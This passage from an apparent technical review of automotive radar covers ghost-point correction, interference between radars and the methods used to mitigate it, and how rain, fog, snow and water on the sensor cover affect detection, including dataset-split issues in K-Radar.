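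Brühl and colleagues cite measurements in which a pedestrian's radar cross-section was as low as 0.01 square metres, at most a thousandth of that of a truck alongside. This is about 22 dB below the average that Zhou and colleagues gave. By the fourth-power law, a radar that can just detect an average pedestrian at 70 metres would detect this one only up to about 19 metres. Beyond that, the echo is lost in the noise, so Brühl and colleagues argue that recall cannot reach 1 even if the software keeps every point the radar delivers. Only better hardware, processing at an earlier stage or another sensor can raise this limit. Precision must also stay above some minimum, because a car that reports too many false obstacles in a crowded street will stop and be unable to continue.

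Brühl and colleagues propose replacing CFAR's uniform false-alarm rate with a threshold that depends on the harm a missed object would cause. A faint point in the car's path would need little evidence to count as a detection, while one behind the car would need much more. The review offers no experiment, but a simple calculation can test the idea.

Assume that the power of both noise and echo varies randomly in the way standard radar theory describes for a fluctuating object. If $P_{fa}$ is the chance that noise crosses the threshold in one cell and $S$ is the average ratio of signal to noise, the chance of detecting the object in one measurement is

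$$P_d = P_{fa}^{\,1/(1+S)}$$

A range–angle map might have 8,192 cells, of which 410 cover the car's path. If $P_{fa}$ is one in 10,000 in every cell, the radar detects a pedestrian whose echo averages ten times the noise in 43 per cent of measurements, and produces an average of 0.82 false detections per measurement. $P_{fa}$ can be raised to one in 1,000 in the path and lowered elsewhere so that the total stays at 0.82. This increases detection to 53 per cent in the path, where the car might hit the pedestrian, and reduces it only to 41 per cent elsewhere.

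The false detections have moved too. There were 0.04 per measurement in the car's path, and there are now 0.41. At ten measurements per second this is about four per second in the one region where a false obstacle can make the car brake. The harm of a false target therefore has to enter the rule as well. If $p$ is the probability that an echo comes from a real object, the car should react when

$$p > \frac{H_{\text{false}}}{H_{\text{false}} + H_{\text{miss}}}$$

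where $H_{\text{false}}$ is the harm of reacting to nothing and $H_{\text{miss}}$ the harm of ignoring a real object. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, a probability of 1 per cent is enough. Behind the car both harms are small and in front of it both are large, so the harm of a miss alone cannot set the threshold.

The proposal is better suited to deciding which faint points deserve a second check. Brühl and colleagues suggest checking them against earlier measurements, an overlapping radar or a camera. Comparison with earlier measurements can filter out noise, but not mirror images that recur, and an overlapping radar can detect the same mirror images. A camera with a clear view could show that nothing is there. As of 2024, Brühl and colleagues had found no fusion method designed to confirm or reject an object at the position of a given radar point, and no radar data set of safety-critical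 scenes on which to test one.

### Correcting ghosts instead of deleting them

A ghost appears in the wrong place, but a real object caused it. If software can work out the path the radar signal took, it can move the point back to that object and keep the information. *Ghost Points Matter* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this with mmTunnel, a roadside radar that monitors traffic from the end of a tunnel.

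The system divides the curved tunnel surface into flat sections. Any radar point outside the lanes must be a ghost, so for each one the system calculates which positions on the road could have produced it by reflection off each section. The radar does not measure height, so the system assumes that the signal hit the vehicle at a point 1.5 metres above the ground. From the candidate positions, it picks the one whose signal path would lose the least power and the one closest to a vehicle in the previous frame, then takes the midpoint.

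He et al. compared correcting radar points that fell outside the lanes with deleting them, using more than 36,000 frames from a public tunnel. F1 was 69.2 per cent with the raw points, 81.3 per cent after deletion and 91.5 per cent after correction. In controlled tests in two closed tunnels, deletion limited recall to 80.1 per cent because it removed the only points that some hidden vehicles produced. Correction helped most in a public-tunnel sequence where a truck hid a car for a long time. The radar found the car in 22.8 per cent of cases with raw points and 85.7 per cent with corrected points.

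The system needs the exact shape of the tunnel and position of the lanes. In the controlled tests, the team calibrated the radar by moving reflectors along 300 metres of road in 10-metre steps. Doing this in a public tunnel would require closing it to traffic. Large box trucks also create ghost targets inside the lanes, where the software classifies them as real.

A moving car has no such survey of its surroundings, so it would have to find the reflecting surfaces as it drives. The tracker of Ding and colleagues tries to do this by looking for straight lines among the stationary points and treating them as possible walls. In a simulation where one vehicle hid another from a stationary radar, this tracker missed 5 per cent of the true positions, compared with 21 per cent for the tracker without a path model. If such a system misplaces the wall, it also moves the ghost to the wrong place, which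 may be on the road.

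## Interference from other radars

The ghosts described so far come from a car's own signal. Other cars' radars transmit in the same band, and the car's receiver can pick up their signals. This interference sometimes creates a false target, but more often it raises the noise level and hides objects with weak echoes.

An interfering signal has a large advantage over an echo because it travels only one way. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, but a signal that comes straight from another radar spreads out only once, so its power falls with the square. If two radars have equal antennas and transmit power and point at each other, the ratio at the receiver is

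$$\frac{P_{\text{interference}}}{P_{\text{echo}}} = \frac{4\pi d^4}{\sigma r^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $\sigma$ its radar cross-section and $r$ the distance to the other radar. Take a car with a cross-section of 10 square metres, 50 metres ahead, and an oncoming radar that is also 50 metres away. The interfering signal is about 3,100 times stronger than the echo, or 35 dB. For a pedestrian of 2 square metres in the same place, the difference is 42 dB. With a clear line of sight, the other radar would have to be 2.8 kilometres away before its signal was as weak as the car's echo. Hille, Auge and colleagues (2022), in *FMCW radar2radar Interference Detection with a Recurrent Neural Network*, note that a radar can therefore suffer interference from a car too far away for it to detect.

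Those figures apply at the antenna, and later processing increases the echo's power relative to the interference. The Fourier transforms gather an echo's power from every sample into one cell, but they spread most interference over many cells. With 512 samples in each of 128 chirps, this raises the ratio of echo to interference power by a factor of up to 65,536, or 48 dB. If interference filled the whole measurement evenly, the echo from the car in the example would be 13 dB above the interference and the pedestrian's 6 dB above it. Both are below the usual detection threshold of 15 to 20 dB.

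### Crossing sweeps and matching sweeps

Interference usually fills only part of a measurement. Two radars with different settings sweep at different slopes, so their frequencies cross and move apart again. The receiver's filter removes beat frequencies above some limit $F$, and the other radar gets through only while the two frequencies are closer together than that. Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020), in *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals*, give the length of the burst as

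$$T_{\text{burst}} = \frac{2F}{|S_1 - S_2|}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two slopes. With slopes of 21 and 11 MHz per microsecond and a limit of 10 MHz, the burst lasts 2 microseconds, about a sixth of a 12.8-microsecond chirp. If the slopes differ by only 1 MHz per microsecond, it covers the entire chirp.

During the burst, the beat frequency sweeps across the whole band, so the interference raises the noise floor at every distance. If a burst covers one sixth of every chirp in the example, the car's signal is about 21 dB above the interference and the pedestrian's about 14 dB. A detector with a threshold of 15 dB therefore finds the car but misses the pedestrian. Because CFAR adjusts its threshold to the local noise, this kind of interference may cause few false alarms, but the radar detects fewer objects and its list of points looks like one from a road with less on it.

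A false target appears when the other radar sweeps at the same slope, because the difference between the two frequencies then stays constant, as it does for an echo. Hille and colleagues call this improbable, and a short calculation supports them. For a sharp peak, the beat frequency must drift by less than one range cell during the chirp. With a sweep of 1 GHz in 40 microseconds, the slopes must agree to about one part in 40,000. To appear within 120 metres, the interfering chirp must also arrive within 0.8 microseconds of the start of the radar's own chirp, and keep doing so throughout the frame. Two cars with the same model of radar can have matching slopes, in which case only a difference in timing prevents a false target. The false target can be much stronger than a real car because its signal has travelled only one way. Someone could also transmit false signals deliberately, so the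 case matters for security even if it rarely happens by accident.

### How common interference is

Christian Oswald, Johanna Rock, Franz Pernkopf and others at Graz University of Technology have worked on interference for years with the chip maker Infineon. In *Complex Signal Denoising and Interference Mitigation for Automotive Radar Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rock, Toth and colleagues (2019) expected interference to increase because cars carry more radars and each radar sweeps a wider band to achieve finer range resolution. They call the band "non-regulated", which is accurate in the sense that cars do not normally coordinate when and at what frequency they transmit, but radio rules do limit the frequencies and power of car radars.

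This argument is based on the number of sensors, and neither the Graz papers nor Hille and colleagues give a measured rate of interference in traffic. As an invented example, suppose that each radar in view spoils one chirp in twenty, independently of the others. Two radars would then spoil about 10 per cent of the chirps, and twenty would spoil about 64 per cent. This growth matters because some remedies depend on most chirps being clean.

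### Avoiding the other signal

Ristea and colleagues list ways designers can try to prevent interference between radars. A radar can transmit for a smaller share of the time, vary the pause between chirps or vary their slope. It can move to another part of the band when it detects interference, add a code to its signal, or shape its antenna pattern to receive less from the interferer's direction. It can also wait until no other radar is transmitting, or cars can coordinate their transmission times over a radio link.

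Varying the timing works best against false targets, because it prevents an interferer from staying aligned from chirp to chirp. It is less effective against crossing sweeps, which can interfere without being aligned. Dividing the band reduces both kinds of interference but makes range resolution coarser. Splitting the 4 GHz between 77 and 81 GHz into four channels changes each radar's resolution from 3.75 to 15 centimetres, and a busy road has many more than four radars. Antennas with crossed polarisation weaken the interferer by around 20 dB, which is less than the 35 dB in the example, and reflections from the ground can reduce the benefit. Hille and colleagues add that communication between cars introduces delays.

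### Blanking the damaged samples

The simplest repair is blanking, also called zeroing, in which software finds the burst in the received signal and sets those samples to zero. This removes the interference, but also the part of every echo that arrived at the same time. Blanking a 2-microsecond burst removes a sixth of the chirp, and blanking a burst from a radar with a similar slope can remove all of it.

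Blanking also creates errors. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (Oswald and Pernkopf, 2025) explains that the bursts cover a different amount of each chirp, so the software removes more from some chirps than from others. This makes an echo's strength fluctuate from chirp to chirp, and the transform that measures speed turns the fluctuation into sidelobes along the speed axis. A single car can therefore produce extra detections at the right distance but the wrong speeds. In the paper's simulations, blanking with perfect knowledge of the bursts found most objects but had a high false-alarm rate.

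In practice the software also has to find the bursts. Hille and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which processes a signal one sample at a time, only on simulated signals without interference. The network predicts the next sample, and if the real sample differs by more than a set amount, the system marks it for blanking. Because the network never trains on interference, it cannot overfit to particular interference patterns. In simulation, detection followed by blanking improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 30 dB. But the system marks anything unusual, including signals strong enough to saturate the receiver. A large object close to the car can produce such signals, and blanking them would remove part of the object's echo.

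Other classical methods are designed to keep more of the signal. One fills the blanked gaps with an estimate based on the strongest echoes. Another, ramp filtering, compares the chirps in a frame and keeps the minimum or median strength at each distance. The median works only when most chirps are clean, so it would fail in the invented example with twenty radars. Ramp filtering also leaves phase errors, and the radar needs the phase to measure speed and direction.

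### Networks that restore the clean signal

A neural network can instead learn to remove interference from a range–speed map. The Graz and Infineon team first did this in 2019 with fully simulated data. The network slides small filters across the map, as an image network does, and training adjusts the filters until the output matches the same map without interference. Rock and colleagues require that the processing leave no artefacts that a detector would report as objects, which matters for safety.

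*Deep Interference Mitigation and Denoising of Real-World FMCW Radar Signals* (Rock, Toth and colleagues, 2020) added simulated interference to recordings of inner-city traffic from a radar mounted on a cargo bicycle, producing pairs of maps that differed only in the interference. The best network produced a signal 32.7 dB above the remaining noise and interference, compared with 27.7 dB for the original recordings without interference, so it had also removed ordinary noise. The score covers only the most prominent peaks in the clean recording, so a network that erased a faint pedestrian along with the noise could still score well.

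The network also had to be small, because a radar chip has little memory. *Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (Rock, Roth and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with three layers and 1,584 parameters. Storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 cut memory use from 870 to 218 kilobytes, nearly all of it for intermediate results. To test the effect on detection, the team ran CFAR on the repaired maps and compared its detections with objects that people had marked in the clean maps.

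| Method | F1 | Million operations per map |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 32-bit | 89.6% | 15.3 |
| Network, 8-bit | 89.4% | 15.3 |
| Ramp filtering | 87.5% | 3.1 |
| Blanking with gaps filled | 86.0% | 3.9 |
| Blanking | 85.2% | 2.8 |

The compression barely reduced accuracy. The network scores only about two points higher than ramp filtering, though, and needs five times as many operations. It also did badly on some maps, which the average doesn't show. On its worst map, the 8-bit network scored 57 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the worst map without interference and zero for the worst map with untreated interference.

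For all these scores, the team simulated interference with the same range of settings for training and testing. In *Robust Radar* (Pelzl, 2022), an article from the university, Pernkopf said that the successful tests had used interference similar to the training data. Until then, "even the smallest changes to the measurement data" had made the output collapse, Pernkopf said, and the system missed objects or detected them incorrectly.

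### What changed interference did to the networks

Graz and Infineon worked on this weakness in REPAIR, a project that ran from October 2021 to March 2025. The summary of its final report, published by the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) in the record *REPAIR* (2025), confirms Pernkopf's account that prediction quality broke down when the interference parameters in a test differed from those in training. The project's solutions included a network that handles interference from any direction, a different way of training, and a method that needs no learned network. The project also worked on uncertainty estimates that could trigger an emergency routine.

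The published experiment on changed conditions, in *Angle-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Interference Mitigation in Automotive Radar* (Oswald, Toth and colleagues, 2023), concerns the interferer's direction. It compared a new network with an older one that received the maps of all 16 antennas as separate inputs. An interferer's direction determines how the phase of its signal changes from antenna to antenna. The older network learned the phase combinations in its training data, but nothing in its design made it treat a new direction in the same way.

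A further Fourier transform turns the antenna signals into an angle axis before the new network processes them. Interference from one direction then lies mostly around one angle and its mirror image, and interference from another direction makes a similar pattern elsewhere on the axis. The network's filters slide along angle as well as range and speed, so a filter that detects the pattern at 45 degrees can also detect it at 10 degrees. This property is called angle equivariance, meaning that a shift in the input's angle produces the same shift in the output.

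The team trained each network twice, once with interference from all directions and once with interference from 45 degrees only. Every test used interference from all directions. The methods that need no training have the same score in both columns.

| Method | F1, trained on all directions | F1, trained on 45° only |
|---|---|---|
| Older network (23,152 parameters) | 83.5% | 53.5% |
| New network, large (38,494) | 96.7% | 83.0% |
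| New network, small (2,760) | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| Ramp filtering | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Blanking | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| No mitigation | 54.5% | 54.5% |

When interference came from new directions, the older network did slightly worse than no mitigation. The small new network lost only about three points. The large one lost nearly 14 and fell just below ramp filtering, which suggests that it had used its extra capacity to memorise the single training direction. Choosing between the two by their scores under familiar conditions would have meant picking the more fragile one. Even the small network lost some accuracy, because interference spreads out more when its direction falls between two angle cells than when it falls exactly on one.

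The test changed only the direction and kept the sweep settings, the number of interferers and the radar the same, so it does not establish how the new network would perform under interference from an unfamiliar type of radar.

### Training with the detector included

The change in training addressed a mismatch between the older networks' training goal and the detection step. The networks learned to make every cell of the map as similar as possible to the clean one, but detection depends only on whether a cell stands out from its neighbours. An output can be close to the clean map on average and still have peaks too low for CFAR to find.

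In *End-to-End Training of Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (Oswald, Toth and colleagues, 2023), the team therefore placed CFAR behind the network during training and scored the resulting detections. A hard threshold gives the training algorithm no guidance, because a tiny change in the network usually leaves every detection as it was. The team replaced it with a smooth curve:

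$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\beta - R)/\tau}}$$

Here $R$ is the strength of a cell relative to its surroundings, $\beta$ is the detection threshold and $\tau$ sets how gradual the curve is. The value of $\hat{y}$ moves gradually from 0 (no object) towards 1 (object) as $R$ rises past $\beta$, so the algorithm can measure whether a small change helped. Most cells are empty, so a network could score well by reporting no objects. The team therefore weighted errors on occupied cells three times as heavily as errors on empty ones.

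They also simplified the filters. A single filter that covers seven cells each in range, speed and angle has 343 weights. Three filters of seven weights each, applied one after another, have 21 in total and can still describe a real object, because it usually appears as a star with arms along the three axes.

With these changes, a network of 632 parameters reached an F1 of 92.1 per cent. The best network trained to copy the clean map reached 71.2, and the best trained to copy only its strength reached 83.5. Blanking scored 65.5, and using no mitigation scored 30.6. The interference, test data and scoring rules differed from those in the other Graz experiments, so the percentages are comparable only within each experiment.

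The FFG summary links this training to more reliable predictions. The experiment supports that for interference like that seen in training, since the training and test data again had the same range of settings. The training targets were also CFAR's detections on the clean map, so the network learns to recover what that detector would have found, and training does not reward it for keeping a pedestrian whom the detector would have missed. Oswald and colleagues conclude that they cannot guarantee correct behaviour if, for instance, the sensor's characteristics drift or the weather changes.

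### Removing interference by rotation

REPAIR's remaining method, the fractional Fourier transform, uses prior knowledge of the interference. On a graph of the beat signal's frequency against time, an echo is a horizontal line because its frequency is constant, while a burst from a crossing sweep is a sloping line. An ordinary Fourier transform in effect rotates this graph by 90 degrees, which gathers each horizontal line into a narrow peak. A fractional Fourier transform can rotate it by any angle, and at the right angle it gathers the sloping line into a peak instead.

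Oswald and Pernkopf based a mitigation method on this property. The software computes the transform at 113 angles between −80 and 80 degrees and finds the highest peak. If the peak is at least 20 dB above its surroundings, the software treats it as interference and sets it and its nearest neighbours to zero. It repeats the search until no peak passes the test. A final rotation to 90 degrees produces the range measurement, which the radar would need anyway.

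Each pass removes only a few per cent of the values, whatever the slope of the interfering sweep, while blanking removes more as that slope gets closer to the radar's own. Every setting has a clear purpose, so an engineer can work out why the method removed something. For example, the limit of 80 degrees keeps the search away from the angle at which real objects form peaks. Because of this limit, the method also leaves in place a false target from a matching sweep, which looks just like an echo.

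In 250 simulated measurements with up to three interferers, the method did better than blanking and ramp filtering on all six measures, including detection and false-alarm rates. Oswald and Pernkopf left a comparison with neural networks for future work. They prefer methods of this kind for a safety-critical sensor because nobody has yet proved that neural networks are robust in this use.

### Tests on real interference

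In 2020, Rock and colleagues named the collection of real interference as the most important next task. It is difficult because training and scoring require the same scene with and without interference at the same moment, which ordinary traffic does not provide. The 2022 work on 8-bit networks recorded a real interfering radar in a static scene and added its signal to a city recording. On a single map, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 32 to 19 dB, and the 32-bit network, trained only on simulated interference, raised it to 26 dB, recovering a little over half the loss.

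According to FFG's summary, tests on public radar data confirmed that the fractional Fourier method works under real conditions, but the published evidence is thin. *On the Fractional Fourier Transform for FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation* (Oswald, Kulmer and Pernkopf, 2026) compares the repaired map of one measured frame by eye with the next frame, which had no interference. The two matched closely, and echoes that the interference had hidden reappeared. A single frame can show that real interference resembles the simulated kind, but an error rate can't be estimated from it.

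Ristea and colleagues trained a network on simulated signals with up to three interferers and tested it with up to six. The average phase error was 6.6 degrees, compared with 12.6 for blanking, and they report that the network also generalised to real data. *Deep Unfolding Using Score-based Generative Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, from Eindhoven, describes such networks in general as effective on data like their training data but often poor at adapting to changing surroundings. It proposes combining a signal model with a network.

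Very strong interference could defeat any of these methods by exceeding the range the receiver can measure. The receiver then cuts off the tops of the waves, which is called clipping, before the software gets the signal. Oswald and Pernkopf expect clipping to add sloping lines, which their method could remove, but also to blur the original line so that it no longer forms a sharp peak. They have not yet determined how much clipping the method can tolerate.

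## Rain, snow and fog

Engineers often say that radar works in any weather because of its wavelength. A 77 GHz wave is about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are less than a tenth of a millimetre across and barely disturb it. The same droplets scatter light strongly, which is why fog blinds cameras and lidar. Some researchers now assume in their tests that weather does not affect radar. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) degraded the camera and lidar data with simulated rain and fog but left the radar data unchanged, because earlier studies had found radar stable and no validated model of its degradation existed.

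The claim that radar works in bad weather can mean that the signal gets through, that a network trained on radar data still finds objects, or that the vehicle is safe, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### Losses in the air

Weather affects the signal in two ways, which *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) calls attenuation and backscattering. In attenuation, the signal loses power because drops or flakes absorb it or scatter it out of the beam. In backscattering, they scatter part of it back to the radar, where it appears as clutter.

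Engineers give attenuation in decibels per kilometre. The standard model for rain, ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), from the UN agency that coordinates radio use, has the form

$$\gamma = kR^{\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ is the loss per kilometre, $R$ is the rain rate in millimetres per hour, and $k$ and $\alpha$ depend on the frequency. For heavy rain of 25 mm/h, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a loss of about 10 dB per kilometre at 77 GHz.

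Outdoor measurements agree with this. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, describe a test site where the National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office pointed car sensors at fixed targets up to 250 metres away for two years. Five instruments across the site measured raindrop size. During one cloudburst of more than 100 mm/h, with some hail, the echo from a reflector 175 metres away fell by 20 dB and almost disappeared. Over that day's rain, the echo weakened by 0.157 dB for each additional mm/h of rainfall. Over the 350-metre round trip, this equals 11 dB per kilometre at 25 mm/h and 45 dB per kilometre at 100 mm/h.

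The effect of fog depends on how much water it holds, because the droplets are far smaller than the wavelength. At 77 GHz, the usual absorption formula gives a loss of about 3 dB per kilometre for each gram of water per cubic metre of air. *Indicators for the Signal Degradation and Optimization of Automotive Radar Sensors* (Hassen, 2006), a thesis funded by Bosch, puts the water content at 0.03 grams per cubic metre for light fog and up to 2 grams for heavy fog. The loss is therefore between about 0.1 and 6 dB per kilometre.

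Ice absorbs much less than liquid water, so Hassen treats the loss in dry snow as negligible and expects wet snow to cause less loss than moderate rain. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* instead estimates a loss of 6 dB per kilometre for snowfall of 10 mm/h, and more if the snow is wet. The fit from the British site gives 4.5 dB per kilometre for rain at the same rate.

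The table shows how these losses affect the detection range of the radar described earlier, which in clear air can detect a truck at up to 200 metres and a pedestrian at up to 70 metres.

| Weather | Loss per km | Pedestrian | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.1 dB | 70 m | 200 m |
| Heaviest fog, or snow at 10 mm/h | 6 dB | 67 m | 177 m |
| Rain at 25 mm/h | 10 dB | 65 m | 165 m |
| Rain at 100 mm/h | 45 dB | 53 m | 112 m |

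The truck loses more range than the pedestrian because its echo has further to travel through the rain. Only the cloudburst makes a large difference at the distances where a city car has to react to a pedestrian.

Radar's advantage over lidar is clear in fog but much less clear in rain. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled both sensors over 200 metres and found that rain weakened radar more than lidar, though neither lost much. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* reports that lidar loses 35 dB per kilometre when visibility is below half a kilometre, more than three times the loss it gives for radar. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers calculate the loss for lidar. Smith and colleagues point out that raindrops scatter much of the light forwards, so the usual coefficient can overstate how much the beam loses.

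Backscatter matters most for objects that reflect weakly. The rain echo in one cell of the radar tensor depends on the volume of air the cell covers, which grows with the square of distance because the beam spreads. The rain echo therefore falls only with the square of distance, while a pedestrian's falls with the fourth power. As a result, a pedestrian's echo has nine times less margin over the rain at 60 metres than at 20. Narrower beams help, because a beam one degree wide in both directions contains about 200 times less rain than one 14 degrees wide. Water thrown up by other vehicles also creates clutter, and this spray can cause false positives, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021).

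### Water on the sensor cover

Attenuation in the air decreases as an object gets closer, but water on the plastic cover in front of the antennas weakens every echo by the same factor, even one from a pedestrian ten metres away.

Smith and colleagues saw signs of this on a foggy morning in March 2022. Visibility was steadily low from about 3 am, but the radar echoes kept weakening for hours. The amount of water in the air could not explain the decline, which the team attributes to droplets collecting on the sensor and the reflectors. After the fog lifted, the echoes from two reflectors recovered, but those from the third stayed weak. The radar also took some time to recover after heavy rain.

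In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), from Halmstad University and Volvo Cars, put water, dust and mud on a plastic plate 4 millimetres thick and measured how much radar waves weakened as they passed through it. Dry dust reduced the signal by at most 3 dB. Three millilitres of water reduced it by more than 20 dB where the water was thickest, and a 2-millimetre layer of wet mud reduced it by 8 to 17 dB, depending on the dust and the frequency. A radar's signal crosses the sensor's cover on the way out and again on the way back, so a loss of 6 dB each way halves the detection range.

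The plate lay flat in the water test, but a car's sensor cover is nearly vertical, so much of the water would run off. Mud is the more realistic problem because it sticks and holds moisture. Kang and colleagues also put the muddy plate in front of a working radar, with a device that imitated a large vehicle 30 metres away. Wet mud cut the echo from 58 to 42 dB, and ten minutes of drying in an oven at 42 °C brought it back to 51 dB. The 16 dB drop is only about half what the one-way measurement would predict for a signal that crosses the plate twice, so losses measured on a plate can't be converted directly into detection range.

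Chen, Gourova and colleagues (2017) found in *The Influence of the Water-covered Dielectric Radome on 77GHz Automotive Radar Signals* that even a thin film of water on the radar's cover causes considerable signal loss. Hassen warns that such a film can stop a radar from working altogether. Hassen's remedy was to have the radar detect the film from its own returned signal. A layer of ice, by contrast, has no effect, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*. Snow on the cover is therefore likely to do most harm when it melts.

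### Why the scores rise in bad weather

Most evidence on how trained networks perform in bad weather comes from K-Radar, a dataset of about 35,000 frames from 58 recordings made in South Korea in seven kinds of weather. It includes lidar and camera data alongside the radar tensors. Leitgeb and colleagues tested RADE-Net on K-Radar and compared the results with published scores for other models, including the lidar network Voxel R-CNN. The table gives average precision (AP) for cars.

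| Weather | RADE-Net (radar) | Voxel R-CNN (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.7 | 81.8 |
| Overcast | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Fog | 85.4 | 48.8 |
| Rain | 55.4 | 47.1 |
| Sleet | 63.6 | 46.9 |
| Light snow | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| Heavy snow | 67.6 | 37.2 |

Lidar performs much better than radar in normal weather but worse in all other weather conditions, which is consistent with the physics. However, fog cannot make a car easier for radar to detect, so something else must explain why RADE-Net scores 25 points higher in fog than in clear weather.

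Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the rise to differences between weather conditions in the number and distance of labelled objects. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (Hamilton and Heckman, 2026) lists the contents of 19 of the recordings. The one in fog shows a mountain road by day, with 0.9 labelled objects per frame. The clear-weather recordings range from almost empty roads to a highway with 7.4 objects per frame. On an emptier road, cars hide one another less often and there are fewer large vehicles to confuse with cars.

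Models that rely partly on cameras show the same pattern. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested a model that combines camera and radar, and its AP for cars rose from 25.0 in normal weather to 44.8 in fog. Fog does not help a camera, so the fog scenes must be easier. If so, the lidar network's fall from 81.8 to 48.8 probably understates how much fog harms lidar.

The lidar-based labels may also inflate the scores, because a distant car that the lidar failed to detect in fog or snow has no label, and missing it does not count as an error. The test area extends 72 metres ahead but only 6.4 metres to each side, which covers roughly the car's own lane and one lane either side.

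RADE-Net's good results are also largely limited to cars. The version trained on four classes had an overall AP of only 5.4 for pedestrians, with 1.0 in normal weather and in rain, 1.4 in sleet and 15.4 in fog. Leitgeb and colleagues give no pedestrian score for snow. For buses and trucks, AP was 37.3 in normal weather, 1.1 in rain and 65.9 in heavy snow. These differences are again probably due more to the recordings than to the weather.

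### Test frames from the training drives

K-Radar's official split takes its 17,458 training frames and 17,536 test frames from the same recordings. Each recording is short and its frames are similar, so a test scene can be almost identical to one in the training set. RADE-Net uses this split, which means it had already trained on the same snowfall and road when it scored 67.6 in heavy snow.

In *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024), Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart split the K-Radar data again so that no recording appeared in both the training and test sets. They warn that this may lower scores. On the official split, K-Radar's baseline network, RTNH, had an AP for cars of 49.9 in normal weather and 44.5 in heavy snow. On the new split, after training on all seven kinds of weather,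 its AP was 32.3 in normal weather and 17.8 in heavy snow.

Removing the shared recordings probably caused part of that drop, but the team also halved the number of training frames, widened the test area and added a second object class. In light snow, the score rose from 50.6 to 81.7, which removing the shared recordings cannot have caused. With so few recordings of each kind of weather, the score depends heavily on which ones are in the test set.

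### Training only on normal weather

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the weather from the difficulty of the scenes. They trained one model only on normal weather and another on a mixture of all seven conditions, then tested both on the same frames. Hard scenes lower the accuracy of both models, so if only the model trained on normal weather does badly, the cause is domain shift. Each training set had 8,764 frames, so neither model had more data. The team ran each experiment three times and repeated it with another network, SECOND. The table gives 3D AP for cars, which requires the predicted box to match the real one in height as well as position.

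| Test weather | RTNH, trained on normal | RTNH, trained on mixture | SECOND, trained on normal | SECOND, trained on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.9 | 32.3 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Overcast | 30.2 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 29.7 |
| Fog | 53.2 | 67.1 | 42.7 | 60.3 |
| Rain | 23.4 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 37.2 |
| Sleet | 21.0 | 53.9 | 23.7 | 58.2 |
| Light snow | 17.8 | 81.7 | 20.6 | 87.2 |
| Heavy snow | 0.00 | 17.75 | 0.8 | 27.1 |

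In light snow, RTNH scored about 82 when its training data included bad weather and about 18 when it did not. In heavy snow, its score fell from 17.75 to zero. The radar signal in light snow was evidently good enough, since the model trained on bad weather detected most of the cars. The other model had not learned how cars appear in radar data under those conditions. Including bad weather in the training data did not lower the score in normal weather, even though the mixed set contained fewer normal frames.

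The model trained on normal weather found some cars in heavy snow despite its 3D AP of zero, but it placed or sized their boxes badly. When Zhang and colleagues ignored height and compared only the outlines on the ground, it scored 11.0, compared with 40.1 for the other model. For buses and trucks, it scored zero by both measures, in sleet and in heavy snow.

The average power of the radar points was much lower in snow than in normal weather. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ice or snow may have blocked the sensor, while in rain and sleet they suspect clutter and backscatter. If they are right about the snow, such a blockage harms a network by weakening the echoes and making the remaining ones unlike those it trained on.

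Using equal training sets does not separate the effect of snow from the effect of the road where it was recorded. Both of the heavy-snow recordings that Hamilton and Heckman list show a highway at night, so a model trained on one may do better on the other partly because of the road rather than the snow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that snow is scarce in K-Radar. The collapse is too large and too consistent across two networks to dismiss, but some of it may not be due to snow.

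### The opposite result on Bosch's data

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on a private Bosch dataset and got the opposite result. The dataset has 180,000 training frames and about 65,000 test frames, recorded in eight German cities on 27 days, with separate days for training and testing. It uses five forward-facing 4D radars instead of one. The weather was normal, overcast or rainy, with no snow or fog.

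Models trained in normal or overcast weather worked well in rain, where their 3D AP for cars was around 6 per cent higher than that of a model trained in rain. The rain-trained model transferred badly to normal weather, where its 3D AP was 7.4 per cent below that of a model trained in those conditions. Training on a mixture of all three conditions brought no benefit. On K-Radar, by contrast, RTNH had scored 17 points lower when rain was left out of the training data.

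One explanation the team offers is that K-Radar may be too small to be representative. The number of frames alone can't be the reason, because the Bosch pattern was the same with 60,000, 20,000 and 10,000 training frames, and the smallest set is close to the size used for K-Radar. The number of different roads and days may still matter.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on how each dataset turns the radar tensor into points. K-Radar keeps a fixed percentage of the cells with the highest power, while Bosch uses a CFAR-type peak detector. If wet snow weakens the echoes from cars while falling flakes add echoes of their own, a fixed percentage would still yield the same number of points, but more of them would come from snow or noise. A CFAR detector would adjust to the higher background and return fewer points, which may look more like the points the network trained on.

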